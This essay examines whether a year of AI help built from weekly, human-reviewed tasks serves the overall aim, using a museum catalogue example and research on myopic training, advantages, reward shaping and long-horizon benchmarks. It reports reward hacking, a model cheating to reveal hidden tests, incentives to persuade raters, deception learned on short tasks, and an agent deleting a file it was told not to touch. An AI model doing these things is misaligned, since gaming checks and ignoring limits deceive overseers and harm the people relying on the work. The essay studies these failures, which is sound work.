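# Whether a chain of short, human-reviewed tasks adds up to coherent year-long help from an AI

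## A year of help built from weekly reviewed tasks

A person who wants an AI system's help with a year-long project can hand over the whole project and look at the result at the end of the year, or she can assign one week of work at a time and review each result before setting the next task. Weekly review puts a human decision between stages, which appeals to anyone who would rather not leave an AI alone for a year. Its effect on the project is less clear, because each of the fifty-two pieces of work could deserve approval and together they could still fall short of what she wanted. The question is how far a series of short, reviewed tasks serves the aim of the whole project, beyond passing each review.

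A *step* is a piece of work, usually lasting a week, that the AI finishes and a person, the *reviewer*, judges before the next begins. A *chain* is a series of steps in which each starts from what the previous one produced. A *weekly review* is the reviewer's judgement of one step, made when the step ends and before anyone can see its later effects. The *overall aim* is what she wants from the whole project, as opposed to her instructions for any one step.

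Suppose a museum has eighty years of paper files and an old database that nobody on the staff fully understands. An AI has a year to turn them into a catalogue that the public can search and the staff can maintain. The registrar, who keeps the museum's records, reviews the AI's work. Each Monday she writes an instruction, such as "transcribe the cards for the ceramics", and each Friday she looks over the result and decides whether to continue. The notes, files and instructions that pass from one week to the next are the *handoff*, and an AI that starts each week afresh has nothing else to work from.

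The project also has a *long-run value*, which is how well one can expect it to end given its current state. Two versions of the catalogue might hold the same number of finished records in June but differ a good deal in long-run value because only one uses a consistent list of makers' names. Someone reviewing a week's work can easily miss this difference. Someone doing a *whole-project review*, which judges the full sequence of steps and their combined result, is more likely to find it.

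### Why judge an AI by the week

Part of the case for weekly review is that it produces fifty-two assessments a year, while judging only the outcome produces one. That one assessment comes too late to change anything and gives little help in finding the cause of a problem. If visitors cannot find anything in the finished catalogue, the fault may lie in week 2 or week 40. These limits matter even more for training. In *reinforcement learning*, a system tries actions, and an algorithm adjusts it to favour those that earn a higher score, called the *reward*. A developer training on year-long projects would have to run a great many of them to collect a useful number of scores. Some of the delay would remain however fast the AI worked, because somebody has to scan the paper and the public has to try the search page.

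People can also inspect a week's work. The registrar can pull fifty new records on a Friday afternoon and compare them with the cards. She cannot do that for the whole collection in December, and by then she may not remember the reasons for the categories.

The remaining motive is safety. Training that rewards a system only for results within a week does not directly encourage schemes that take months to succeed. Rohin Shah, who heads work on AGI alignment and safety at Google DeepMind, argued along these lines in a June 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, speaking for himself and not for the company. He granted that developers might accidentally train an AI to be deceptive, but said they would run reinforcement learning maybe "over a week or a month at most", not over year-long stretches of activity. He thought the default prediction was therefore a system that does whatever gets it a high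 score at the end of that period, whereas an ambition such as taking over the world needs a much longer horizon.

In his write-up of the episode, the interviewer, Robert Wiblin, shortens this to "a week at most" and puts it in the present tense. That version has circulated, and it is stronger than Shah's own words warrant. Shah was giving an insider's expectation, which he qualified with "maybe", and his upper bound was a month. He also conceded that deception learned on short tasks might generalise to long ones, and he knew of no argument that rules this out.

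His prediction is only partly reassuring for the museum. A system that takes every chance to score well by Friday is prone to *reward hacking*, which means earning a high score through behaviour that the designers would reject if they understood it. If the registrar counts completed fields, the AI might fill in missing dates with plausible guesses. *Multi-step reward hacking* is worse, and it requires at least two steps that work together, none of them enough alone. For example, the AI might write a checking program in week 3 that skips the date field, then fill that field in week 9 with guesses, which the program passes. Limiting reward to a single week is meant to remove the incentive for such combinations, but it doesn't remove the incentive for guesses that raise the score on their own.

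### Training in weeks and working in weeks

Shah was talking about training. The registrar's Fridays are an example of deployment, the use of a system after its training. People often confuse the two because both involve short steps, but a developer can use short steps in one without using them in the other.

Training on short tasks affects what a system is inclined to do, while weekly stages limit how much it can do before somebody looks. The museum could have either without the other. It could run a system trained only on tasks that ended within a week from January to December with no reviews. Training gave that system no reward for long schemes, but nobody would be watching if it had picked up a tendency towards them anyway, or if it was simply making a mess of the work. The museum could also take a system trained on projects lasting months, with reward at the end, and run it in weekly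 stages. The registrar could stop it on any Friday, but it may have learned to do things in March for a reward in August, and she would have to recognise this from one week's output.

A developer who trains a system on whole chains of weekly steps has to decide whether a good result in week 30 should count as reward for what the system did in week 5. Ordinary reinforcement learning passes such credit back. In *short-sighted training*, which the technical papers call myopic optimisation, each step earns reward only for its own score and never for what later steps earn. That would seem to leave the system with no reason to do groundwork for later steps. One remedy is *foresight approval* (non-myopic approval in the papers), in which a reviewer predicts how much a step helps the rest of the project and the system receives that prediction as reward before anyone knows the outcome. This leaves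 the planning to the reviewer, and researchers have since tried it in small experiments.

Training and deployment can also overlap. If the developer later uses the registrar's fifty-two verdicts as training data, her reviews become rewards, whether or not she intended that.

### From approval-directed agents to factored cognition

The idea of steering an AI by a person's judgement of each action goes back at least to 2014, when the alignment researcher Paul Christiano described approval-directed agents. A goal-directed agent picks whichever action best advances some objective. Christiano's agent, called Arthur, instead estimates how highly a person called Hugh would rate each available action if Hugh thought it over at length, and takes the one with the highest expected rating. Hugh should give higher ratings to actions he expects to have better consequences, so Arthur's choices reflect Hugh's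 foresight. This limits how well Arthur can act, because a good action must look good to both of them to be chosen. Arthur would not play a brilliant chess move if Hugh could not see its point.

Hugh's rating scale also matters. In Christiano's example, Arthur comes to a bridge that he thinks has a 1 per cent chance of collapsing, and he believes Hugh knows for certain whether it will hold. If Hugh always gives the best action a 1 and everything else a 0, Arthur drives across, because crossing is very probably the best action and the scores don't reflect how bad a collapse would be. A pass-or-fail weekly review has the same defect. An AI choosing how to convert the museum's old database would favour a quick, irreversible method that nearly always works.

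Christiano made two claims for such agents. The first is that they fail gently. If Hugh rates carelessly, Arthur does careless work, whereas an agent with a slightly wrong goal might pursue it hard and hide that it was doing so. This claim is about safety, and a museum with an inattentive registrar would still end up with a poor catalogue. The second is that if Hugh is coherent, actions that he rates highly one at a time produce overall behaviour that he would approve of. The second claim depends almost entirely on Hugh's coherence. A registrar who approves one way of writing names in March and another in June is not coherent, and the catalogue becomes inconsistent even if the AI is honest.

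In a later essay on Arbital, a site for explanatory writing, Christiano grouped these agents with systems that imitate what a user would tell them to do and systems that learn what she would prefer them to do. All three focus on the user's short-term instrumental preferences, the things she wants now as a means to something else. This suits a weekly instruction well, though somebody still has to keep track of the goal the instruction serves.

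It also takes a clever overseer to rate a clever agent. Arbital's *Approval-directed bootstrapping* proposes starting with a weak agent that thinks for a long time, which can oversee a slightly smarter agent, which can then oversee one smarter still. That long stretch of thinking might consist of many short ones. *Factored Cognition*, the project page of Ought, a research organisation that took up this idea, opens with a person who has fifteen minutes and a computer. She can answer many questions, but probably not one from a branch of physics she has never studied. If she can delegate up to 100 tasks to fast copies of herself, each with fifteen minutes, and each copy can do the same, the second layer has up to 10,000 workers. The question is then what she still couldn't answer with their help.

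According to the *factored cognition hypothesis*, hard thinking can be split into small, self-contained pieces that people can do without knowing the big picture. Ought set out to test this, partly through a relay experiment with programming puzzles. The approach was attractive partly because of the data it would produce. If people deliberate in many small recorded actions, a machine can learn to imitate those actions. The museum's case doesn't depend on the full hypothesis, because a week is far longer than fifteen minutes and leaves time to read the handoff and look around. However, Ought's pieces are mostly independent, while each week of the museum's work depends on decisions made in earlier weeks.

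### How long AI tasks are now

Whether a week is a sensible length for each task depends on what an AI can finish. The usual measure is the 50 per cent time horizon from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which a system should succeed half the time. The horizon measures how difficult a task is, and the AI typically works several times faster than the person.

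For much of 2026, METR could not measure time horizons as long as a week. Its test suite consisted mainly of software, machine-learning and security tasks, and from May METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Ajeya Cotra (2026) explained in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that this was because the suite had few very long tasks, and the human times for many of those were guesses. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In a March note on its modelling, METR (2026) said that errors in the task lengths might be inflating the leading models' 50 per cent horizons. One correction would reduce them by about 30 per cent, though METR could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60 per cent.

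On 20 November METR published results from a new suite in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, where Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added that capabilities "are getting harder to measure". In a press account of the results, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Hamza Faisal (2026) cited The Information in reporting that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. A year is nearly six doublings of a week, so models would reach year-long tasks in about twenty months if the trend held.

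That extrapolation deserves little weight for a museum. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relaying MIT Technology Review, described much weaker results on work that calls for judgement, with METR's staff finding none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. In January METR (2026) also put horizons for visual computer use, such as clicking through the windows of an old database, at 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software.

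Records of real work also suggest using shorter steps. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October, the success rate of the company's agents working alone on its own research tasks rose from 23 to 46 per cent for tasks that take a human two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent for tasks that take four to eight. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the commentator Ramez Naam calculated from company data that a success rate of 80 per cent holds only for tasks of up to about 9 minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI, after he adjusted the OpenAI figure upward. METR-style estimates were 41 and 33 times longer, respectively. His exact ratios depend on his adjustments, but OpenAI's figures alone make it look optimistic to expect an AI to complete a week's work unaided outside a benchmark.

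Even if the AI had a 50 per cent horizon of one week, the registrar might not be able to fix every failed week by sending it back for another try. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, METR found that OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If week-long tasks follow the same pattern, the AI would fail some of them however often it repeated them.

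A model can also appear to succeed by cheating. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up, and the model's estimated time horizon depended heavily on how METR counted the runs in which it cheated. In one case, the model packed exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal a hidden test suite. Those submissions are roughly comparable to the work the registrar receives each Friday.

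### How the catalogue could pass and fail

None of these measurements covers a chain of short tasks. METR designs its tasks to be self-contained, and it does not count 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as a 1,000-hour task, since 1,000 people could do them at the same time. Its example of a long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes new problems that make sense only to someone who remembers what has been tried. At the museum, transcribing cards is like the mathematics problems, while deciding what a record should contain and then working with that decision for eleven months is much closer to debugging.

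The AI could satisfy the registrar every Friday and still leave her without a usable catalogue, because the parts may not fit together. For example, it might enter potters' names surname first in week 6 and weavers' names given name first in week 14. Each batch would be consistent on its own, but a visitor searching for a woman who made both pots and cloth would find only her pots or only her cloth.

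The year can also go wrong because nobody revises the strategy. In week 2 the AI proposes arranging everything by donor, as in the paper files, and the registrar agrees. By summer it is clear that the public searches by place and by maker. But each Monday the AI receives a request for another batch of records, each Friday's batch is correct, and no week's task includes reconsidering the plan.

Weekly review can also miss an *accumulated side effect*, a harm made up of many contributions that are each too small for a reviewer to object to. Most weeks, the AI finds some oddity in the old database and writes a short program to handle it. Each program is reasonable on its own. By December there are forty of them, no two quite alike, and the staff who were supposed to maintain the catalogue cannot change a field without breaking something.

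## When good weekly scores add up to a good year

In all of these cases the registrar scored each week by what it produced and ignored its effect on later weeks. She could try to include those effects in her score. Researchers in reinforcement learning have worked out what such a score must contain, and when choosing the highest-scoring option each week also gives the best year. Their theorems cover any series of decisions in which each one changes the starting point of the next. The algebra doesn't depend on how long a step is, so a step can be a move in a game or a week at a museum.

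### The value of a half-finished catalogue

Suppose the year's result is a sum of fifty-two weekly contributions:

result = r₁ + r₂ + … + r₅₂

For now, each r is the number of usable records its week adds to the catalogue. The *state* of the project at the start of a week is everything that affects what can happen from then on, including the records, the old database, the handoff and the paper still in boxes. The long-run value of a state, written V, is the expected sum of r from that week to the end of the year. V plus the number of records already in the catalogue is the expected final total. After week 52, V is zero because no weeks remain.

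V also depends on how the AI will do the remaining work. A *policy* is a rule for choosing what to do in each state. The same half-finished catalogue has a higher V under a good policy than under a poor one. Two useful policies here are the museum's usual way of working and the best possible one.

The *advantage* of an action is the amount by which it changes the expected final result, compared with following the chosen policy:

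advantage = this week's r + V of the next state − V of the present state

If V describes the usual policy, a positive advantage means the action is better than usual. If V describes the best policy, the best action scores zero, and every other action scores below zero by the amount of value it loses the project.

Counting records is a crude way to measure a catalogue, and much of its worth may appear only when the public starts searching it. The formulas can account for this if we set every weekly contribution to zero except the last, which equals the worth of the finished catalogue. V is then the only measure of whether the project is going well, and the number of records finished by Friday matters only because it helps us estimate V.

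### The data format in week 2

In week 2 the AI has to choose a data format for importing records from the old database. With a quick format it can import 3,000 records by Friday, but the format corrupts some fields. The AI will spend time repairing them in each of the next ten weeks, so it will add 400 fewer records per week than it otherwise would. With a careful format it can import only 1,000 records by Friday, but it will have nothing to repair later.

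| | Quick format | Careful format |
|---|---|---|
| Records added in week 2 | 3,000 | 1,000 |
| Change over the ten later weeks | −4,000 | 0 |
| Effect on the final total | −1,000 | +1,000 |

A registrar who counts only this week's records picks the quick format. If she looks at the effect on the final total, she picks the careful format, which leaves that total 2,000 records higher. The quick format leaves a lower final total than importing nothing that week.

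She would have trouble discovering her mistake. At the end of week 2, the quick format is 2,000 records ahead of where the careful one would have been. That lead shrinks by 400 a week and disappears only at the end of week 7, so after a month the quick format would still look better. She also has no second catalogue to compare with, so she sees only a run of disappointing weeks from week 3 onwards.

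She may then blame the wrong week. In week 5 the AI might do as well as anyone could with the format it inherited, and a simple count would still come out 400 records short. Advantages assign the loss to the choice of format in week 2. If the careful format is the best choice, the quick one has an advantage of −2,000. Good repair work in week 5 has an advantage of zero, because it is compared with the best anyone could do from week 5's state.

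### Why advantages add up exactly

In the sum of the fifty-two weekly advantages, the V of every state between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign, as the state that one week leads to, and once with a minus sign, as the state where the next week starts. These terms cancel, leaving the sum of the weekly contributions minus the V of the first state. When chance plays a part, the same cancellation works on average.

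The V of the first state is the result one would expect from the policy that V describes. So the gap between the results of two policies equals the sum of the advantages of one policy's actions, measured with the other policy's V:

result of new policy − result of old policy = expected sum of the new policy's weekly advantages over the old

This is the *performance difference lemma*. Kakade and Langford (2002) proved it in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* for processes with no fixed end, where a discount factor makes later rewards count for less. *Policy Optimization via Adv2* (2023) lists their paper among the first to state it. The plain sum above, which suits a year of fifty-two weeks, is an exercise in Sun's Cornell course note, *Note on Performance Difference Lemma* (2021). *Strongly-polynomial time and validation analysis of policy gradient methods* (2024)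 describes the equation's exactness as striking.

If V describes the museum's usual way of working, and every week the AI takes an action whose advantage is at least zero, the year goes at least as well as usual on average. If V describes the best policy and the AI always takes the highest-scoring action, the year is as good as it can be. The AI does not have to think about August when it chooses in March, because the score already includes the effect on August.

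The proof relies on the definition of a state because Sun's derivation uses the Markov property, which means that what happens next depends only on the present state and the action taken. Two catalogues might look identical on a Friday even though one depends on an undocumented script. They are different states with different long-run values, so a registrar who gives both the same value is not using the score that the lemma requires.

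A registrar who tries to learn advantages from past projects has a further problem, because the lemma averages over the states that the new policy reaches, and her experience comes from the old one. Kakade and Langford called this a measure mismatch. If every earlier project at the museum arranged its records by donor, she might conclude that no change to the indexing would help much, because nobody had reached a state in which an index by place could be useful. Kakade and Langford also warned that switching completely to a policy that is better in most states but worse in a few can do serious damage. Their algorithm blends the new policy into the old one a little at a time and guarantees that each small change is an improvement. At the museum, this might mean trying a new format on one shelf before adopting it for the whole collection.

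A longer project makes the mismatch worse. *Stabilizing Policy Gradients for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* (2025) applies a fixed-length version of the lemma to language model training and derives a guarantee that includes a penalty for judging a new policy on the old policy's states. For a given average change in behaviour per step, that penalty grows with roughly the square of the number of steps, so it would be about four times as large for a year as for half a year. The penalty is a worst-case limit, and the error in real projects may be far smaller.

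### Adding foresight to the weekly count

The registrar could keep her count of records and add a bonus for work that improves the project's prospects. Adding rewards to guide a learner is called *reward shaping*, and it can go wrong. In a 1998 experiment, researchers rewarded a simulated cyclist for progress towards a goal, and it learned to ride in a loop and collect the reward repeatedly. Similarly, if the registrar gave a bonus for each record moved into the new format, the AI could move records out and back in to collect the bonus again.

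Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced some well-known bugs of this kind to bonuses that lack a particular form. In the safe form, every state has a number called its *potential*, and the bonus for a step is the next state's potential minus the present state's. Moving a record into the new format earns a bonus, and moving it out loses the same amount. Over a whole year the intermediate potentials cancel, just as the V terms do in the performance difference lemma. If every finished project has the same potential, every possible year receives the same total bonus, so the bonus cannot change which policy is best. Ng, Harada and Russell also prove that this form is necessary. Apart from a simple rescaling of the original reward, any other change may make a worse policy score highest unless one knows more about the problem.

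This guarantee applies to a learner that adds up rewards over the whole year. Any potential is safe for such a learner, even a poorly chosen one such as the number of boxes opened so far, because the bonuses cancel in the yearly total. An AI that picks the highest score each week doesn't look far enough ahead for the bonuses to cancel, so with that potential it would open boxes.

For weekly choices, the potential has to be the true long-run value under the best policy. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) shows that this potential turns the original reward into the advantage. Ng and his co-authors had already singled it out as especially desirable. Suppose the museum can expect 50,000 more records at the start of week 2. The careful format adds 1,000 and leaves 49,000 to come, so its score is 1,000 + 49,000 −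 50,000 = 0. The quick format adds 3,000 but leaves only 45,000 to come, so its score is −2,000. An AI that considers only Friday's score now chooses the careful format, which is the right choice for the year.

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) describes foresight approval as a kind of reward shaping. How well this approval approximates the true long-run value depends on what the reviewer gets wrong.

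### What small errors can cost

Let the registrar score each option by estimating the project's final result if the AI takes it, and suppose that each estimate is off by at most e in either direction. The best option might look e worse than it is, while some other option looks e better than it is. The option she chooses can therefore be as much as 2e worse than the best, but no more. By the performance difference lemma, the year's shortfall is the sum of the weekly ones, so fifty-two weeks lose at most

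52 × 2e = 104e

If e is 0.5 per cent of the project's value, the limit is 52 per cent. For a catalogue of 50,000 records, misjudging each option by no more than 250 records could leave the project 26,000 records short.

Kakade and Langford quote an older bound of the same form for discounted problems. An agent that acts on slightly wrong values loses at most 2γε/(1−γ) in performance, where ε is the largest error in those values and γ is the discount factor. Discounted problems have no fixed length, but 1/(1−γ) is the usual measure of how far ahead the agent looks. Setting it to 52 weeks gives a bound of 102ε. The figure of 104e also drops to 102e if the registrar makes no error in the final week, when there are no later weeks for her to misjudge.

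Losing the full 104e is very unlikely, because every week would have to offer an inferior option almost exactly 2e worse than the best, and the registrar would have to misjudge both by the maximum amount in opposite directions. In week 2, the two formats differ by 2,000 records, so a registrar whose errors never exceed 250 would always choose correctly. To choose wrongly, she would have to misjudge each format by about 1,000 records in opposite directions. An error that affects both formats equally does no harm. If she is too optimistic about the old database and adds 200 records to both estimates, their order stays the same.

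Random errors reduce the project's value by much less than the limit suggests. Suppose the AI offers two options each week, and each of the registrar's errors is independent and equally likely to fall anywhere between −e and +e. If one option is worse by g, where g is less than 2e, she chooses it with probability (2e − g)²/8e². The expected loss is greatest when g is two-thirds of e, because she rarely misjudges a large gap and loses little by misjudging a small one. At that gap, she chooses wrongly about two weeks in nine and loses an average of 0.15e a week. Over the year this comes to 7.7e, or slightly under 4 per cent of the project's value when e is 0.5 per cent. Bad choices in different weeks don't cancel out, since each is a loss compared with the best policy. The total is below the limit because in many weeks the errors on the two options partly offset each other and leave the better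 one ahead.

The errors don't offset each other if the registrar always misses the same thing. Suppose she never checks whether makers' names follow a single list. Each week she overrates the option that skips this work and underrates the option that includes it. Her errors are in the same direction all year, so more reviews don't average them out. If the gap between the options is close to 2e every week, the year's losses rise back towards 104e.

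Selection also increases the loss from errors, even when they are random. If the AI drafts a great many alternatives, each worse than the best option by e, and the registrar scores every option, she will almost certainly overrate some alternative by nearly the full e. That brings its score almost level with the true value of the best option, so she picks an inferior one whenever she underrates the best, which happens about half the time. The average loss is then 0.5e a week, or 26e over the year, which is 13 per cent of the project's value instead of 4. This happens without any deception, because picking the highest of many scores favours the options she has overrated.

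An AI can go further than one that drafts at random if training on scores like hers has taught it to exploit the reviewers' blind spots through reward hacking. In small experiments, Farquhar and colleagues found that even noisy foresight can work well, which is consistent with random errors doing little harm. But they also point out that a system rewarded one step at a time still has an incentive to convince a human rater that an action will turn out well.

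### Whether people already rate with foresight

A registrar might not need to estimate V explicitly, because people may already take the consequences into account when they say which of two pieces of work they prefer. The usual methods of learning from human preferences assume instead that people compare only the reward collected within each piece, its *partial return*. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) compared this assumption with one based on *regret*, which is how far a piece of work falls short of the best decisions. For a single step, regret is the negative of the advantage under the best policy.

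They illustrate the difference with two cars near a brick wall. One is speeding towards the wall, and the other has just avoided a crash with only a scrape. Partial return favours the first car because only the second has lost any points so far, while regret favours the second.

The researchers built a delivery game on a ten-by-ten grid for their experiment. A van gained 50 points for reaching its destination and lost 50 for hitting a sheep. Each move carried a small penalty, and the grid also had a few coins and roadblocks. Volunteers recruited online learned the rules by driving the van themselves, then compared pairs of short stretches of driving. After removing people who misunderstood the task or weren't paying attention, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

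Regret predicted these preferences better than partial return did. On a measure of prediction error where random guessing scores 0.69 and lower is better, regret scored 0.57 and partial return 0.62. This means regret gave people's actual choices a typical probability of about 57 per cent, compared with about 54 per cent for partial return and 50 per cent for guessing. The difference is real but small, and most of the variation in people's choices remained unexplained. A separate test also supported regret. Among pairs with the same difference in partial return, people still tended to prefer the stretch that improved the van's position more, with a correlation of at least 0.3.

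In a 2023 paper, Knox and colleagues worked out that if people do rate by regret, a system that learns to predict their preferences learns an approximation of the advantage, even if its developers think they are teaching it a reward. The paper applies this to chatbots such as ChatGPT, whose developers trained them to maximise the score of the next response as though the conversation ended there. Ignoring the rest of the conversation would need some justification if the score covered only the immediate reward, but it is correct if the score is an advantage. This argument reinterprets how those systems were trained. Knox and colleagues did not test whether people rating chatbots think ahead, and their experiments used artificial preferences generated by the regret formula in small grid worlds.

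The experiments found a problem with adding such scores together. A constant error has no effect on an AI that picks the highest score each week, but it can change the behaviour of a system trained to maximise the total. If returning to an earlier state earns a positive total, the system can keep raising its score by repeating the loop and never finishing. Knox and colleagues used this rule to predict which of the two methods would do better. The methods performed differently in 75 of 1,080 runs, and the prediction was correct in 73 of those. A registrar who rates a little too generously every Friday would do no harm to the weekly choices. But if a developer later trained a system to maximise the sum of her ratings, it could learn to prolong a project that it might have finished early.

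People can also learn to rate with more foresight, within limits. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) showed one group the regret of each stretch of driving on screen, and the group's preferences moved clearly towards it. But calculating the regret values they were shown requires the true reward, which nobody has in a real project. In another experiment, the researchers taught ten people to work out regret for themselves. This changed their preferences in the delivery game, but a similar group of ten showed no such effect when they moved on to an unfamiliar spaceship game. Tiredness may explain this, since that group reported more trouble concentrating than one that had learned to use partial return. There was also less room for improvement, because untrained people already leaned towards regret.

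The wording of the question also affected people's preferences. When the researchers asked which path had "better immediate outcomes", preferences shifted significantly towards partial return. Asking which path reflected better decision-making shifted them slightly towards regret, but the change was not statistically significant. With nine people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. Still, a review form with questions only about the week's output may discourage the registrar from thinking ahead.

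Players of the delivery game could see the whole map, including the sheep, and had practised on it minutes earlier. Knox and colleagues acknowledged in 2022 that the regret model assumes people recognise good decisions when they see them, and that this is less true where people have less expertise. The museum registrar may have plenty of foresight about ceramics but very little about data formats. In week 2 she would have to look at 3,000 imported records, most of them apparently fine, and predict ten weeks of repairs. Weekly judging can produce the best possible year if she gets such predictions right. But when the AI simply chooses whatever she scores highest, she has to do all the planning for the rest of the year.

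## Dividing the year into weeks without losing the strategy

The registrar could do that planning a little each Monday, write out all fifty-two tasks in January, or leave the planning to the AI and review only the results. Each option requires dividing the year into weeks, and a careless division can spoil the strategy even if the AI does every task correctly.

### What the weeks have to keep intact

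Some of the museum's tasks depend on others. The AI can't enter makers' names consistently until somebody has settled the list of names, and nobody can settle the list until they have seen enough cards to know which names cause problems. If the list isn't settled until week 10, after nine weeks of transcription at 1,000 cards a week, the AI will have to recheck 9,000 records. A registrar who assigns tasks without planning their order will get good work every Friday and still face this rework.

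Any two weeks' work might also clash over names, dates or record numbers, and fifty-two weeks make 1,326 pairs (52 × 51 ÷ 2), too many for anyone to check. A written standard, the kind of agreed boundary programmers call an *interface*, reduces the job to fifty-two checks, because each week's work is checked only against the standard. But the museum has to write the standard early, when it knows least about its own records, and any mistake in it affects everything the AI builds afterwards.

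Keeping the freedom to change the plan takes extra work. For example, the AI could number each record after its donor, as the paper files do, or spend an extra week giving every record a neutral number. The neutral numbers would save six weeks if the museum ever reorganised the collection, so on average they save time overall when the chance of a reorganisation is above one in six. In that case, they raise the project's long-run value as soon as the AI adopts them, even though the records look no better at the end of the week.

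### The merger in week 20

In week 20 the director announces that the museum will merge with another in January. The other museum has its own catalogue, numbering and list of makers' names. This changes the overall aim, since the museums now need one catalogue for both collections. The most urgent job is to reconcile the two lists of names, which nobody had thought of when the year began.

If the registrar wrote all fifty-two tasks in January and the AI works through them in order, the news doesn't change what the AI does. In week 21 it works on textiles, as planned. The textile records are correct, and on Friday the registrar checks only whether the AI did the week's task. By December the AI has added another 32,000 records under names and numbers that the merged museum will have to convert. A fixed plan does have strengths. The registrar could look at the whole year at once, get the order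 right and settle the standard before work began, and her colleagues could read the plan and object to it. She can replace the plan at any time, but if she has only a list of tasks, she may no longer remember why photographs came before textiles, and her new plan may break a dependency.

A registrar who re-plans every week can respond to a merger with another museum the following Monday, but she will find it hard to work out the consequences. Over twenty weeks the AI has written a set of import programs, and several assume that each record number belongs to only one object. After the merger, two objects may be numbered 1954.12. She has never read the programs, so she sensibly asks the AI to add a field for the other museum's number. The AI does only that, and the programs start combining records of unrelated objects. She also plans in whatever time her other work leaves, and a merger will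 take up much of her time.

An AI that holds the strategy itself can search all its programs for the faulty assumption and draw up a new schedule with the dependencies in order. But somebody has to tell it about the merger first, and much of what matters about a merger is never recorded in a file. The registrar may know that the director has promised donors to keep their names visible, or that the joint staff will be half the present size, and both facts affect what the catalogue should be. She also can't review the AI's work as fully. If the AI chose week 24's task to prepare for week 40, she can judge whether it did the task well, but whether the task was worth doing depends on a plan she didn't make. This arrangement also gives up part of the safety argument for weekly tasks, which was that the AI would not be pursuing anything over months.

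The registrar can combine these arrangements. She can keep a written plan that gives a reason for each task, have the AI propose changes for her to accept or reject, and set dates for reconsidering the whole plan. Nearly all the evidence on how well these arrangements work comes from tasks much shorter than a year.

### A book cut up by rule

In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI (2021) used whole novels to test a division of work fixed in advance. Their language models, from the GPT-3 family, could take in only 2,048 tokens at once, or roughly 1,500 words, so a simple program cut each book into passages short enough to fit, and the model summarised each one. The program then joined these summaries in groups, typically of ten to thirteen at the lowest level, and the model summarised each group. This continued until one summary remained.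 The model was also given as many earlier summaries from the same level as would fit, so that later passages made sense.

People who had not read the book judged one summary at a time, either by writing their own example or by choosing the better of two that the model had produced. The researchers also trained the model on each summary as a separate task, so that "no rewards propagate to other nodes of the tree". This was short-sighted training, with each summary as a step. Wu and colleagues estimated that without dividing the work, each piece of feedback would have cost more than fifty times as much, because somebody would have had to read the entire book.

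The finished summaries matched the quality of human-written ones for about 5 per cent of books, but still set a record on BookSum, a standard test of book-length summarising. The researchers found that the summaries contained important events but often left out important details or "fail[ed] to grasp the broader context".

Their example is Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land*. The best-rated human summary follows him from his schooldays in Hawaii to the presidency and describes how his absences hurt his marriage. The best summary from the model trained with reinforcement learning is mostly a list of events in office, among them the Affordable Care Act, the Deepwater Horizon oil spill and the killing of Osama bin Laden. A version of the model trained only to imitate human examples did worse. Its best summary introduces a woman called Laura who has breast cancer, doesn't explain who she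 is, and moves on to policy in the Middle East. Laura may well belong in a summary of one passage. A person judging the final summary saw only the summaries one level below it, so the reviewer could notice that Laura was out of place but not that something important had been left out further down.

Improving the parts did seem to improve the whole. The researchers generally found that extra training on the lowest level improved the ratings one level up, although they did not measure this systematically. Novels are also an easy case for a fixed division because the book is already finished, so a bad summary of chapter 3 doesn't change what happens in chapter 4. At the museum, the work available in week 4 depends on the decisions made in week 3.

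Later models can take in a whole novel at once, so nobody has to cut up a book to make it fit. But a person still has to read the book to judge the summary properly, and the model may not use all of the text it is given. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that was told not to modify sensitive system files but later wrote and ran a script that deleted one, while the instruction was still in the text it was working from. In the paper's experiments, errors in planning accounted for 46.5 per cent of the failures of Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet, and a shortage of memory for only 2.2 per cent.

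### When the agent makes the plan

Wang and colleagues built a benchmark called HORIZON to find out how agents fail as tasks get longer. They used four kinds of work: finding things and filling in forms on websites, giving commands to an operating system, querying databases, and moving coloured cubes with a simulated two-armed robot. They lengthened the tasks by inserting necessary steps or by joining several short tasks into one. For the website and operating-system work, they started from tasks that OpenAI's GPT-5-mini had completed perfectly, so that most later failures would come from the added length.

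GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet together made 3,132 attempts and failed 1,995 times. (One caption in the paper gives more than 3,100 as the number of failures, but that is the number of attempts.) A language model then read the record of each failed attempt and assigned a cause.

| Kind of work | Attempts | Failures | Planning errors as a share of failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Websites | 767 | 582 | 74.9% |
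| Operating system | 2,146 | 1,282 | 36.7% |
| Databases | 84 | 53 | 79.3% |
| Simulated robot | 135 | 78 | 94.9% |

The robot's figure depends heavily on the design of the experiment. The agent had to write its complete plan before the arms moved, so it couldn't react once they started and could get little wrong except the plan. The museum's AI would work in much the same way under a schedule fixed in January.

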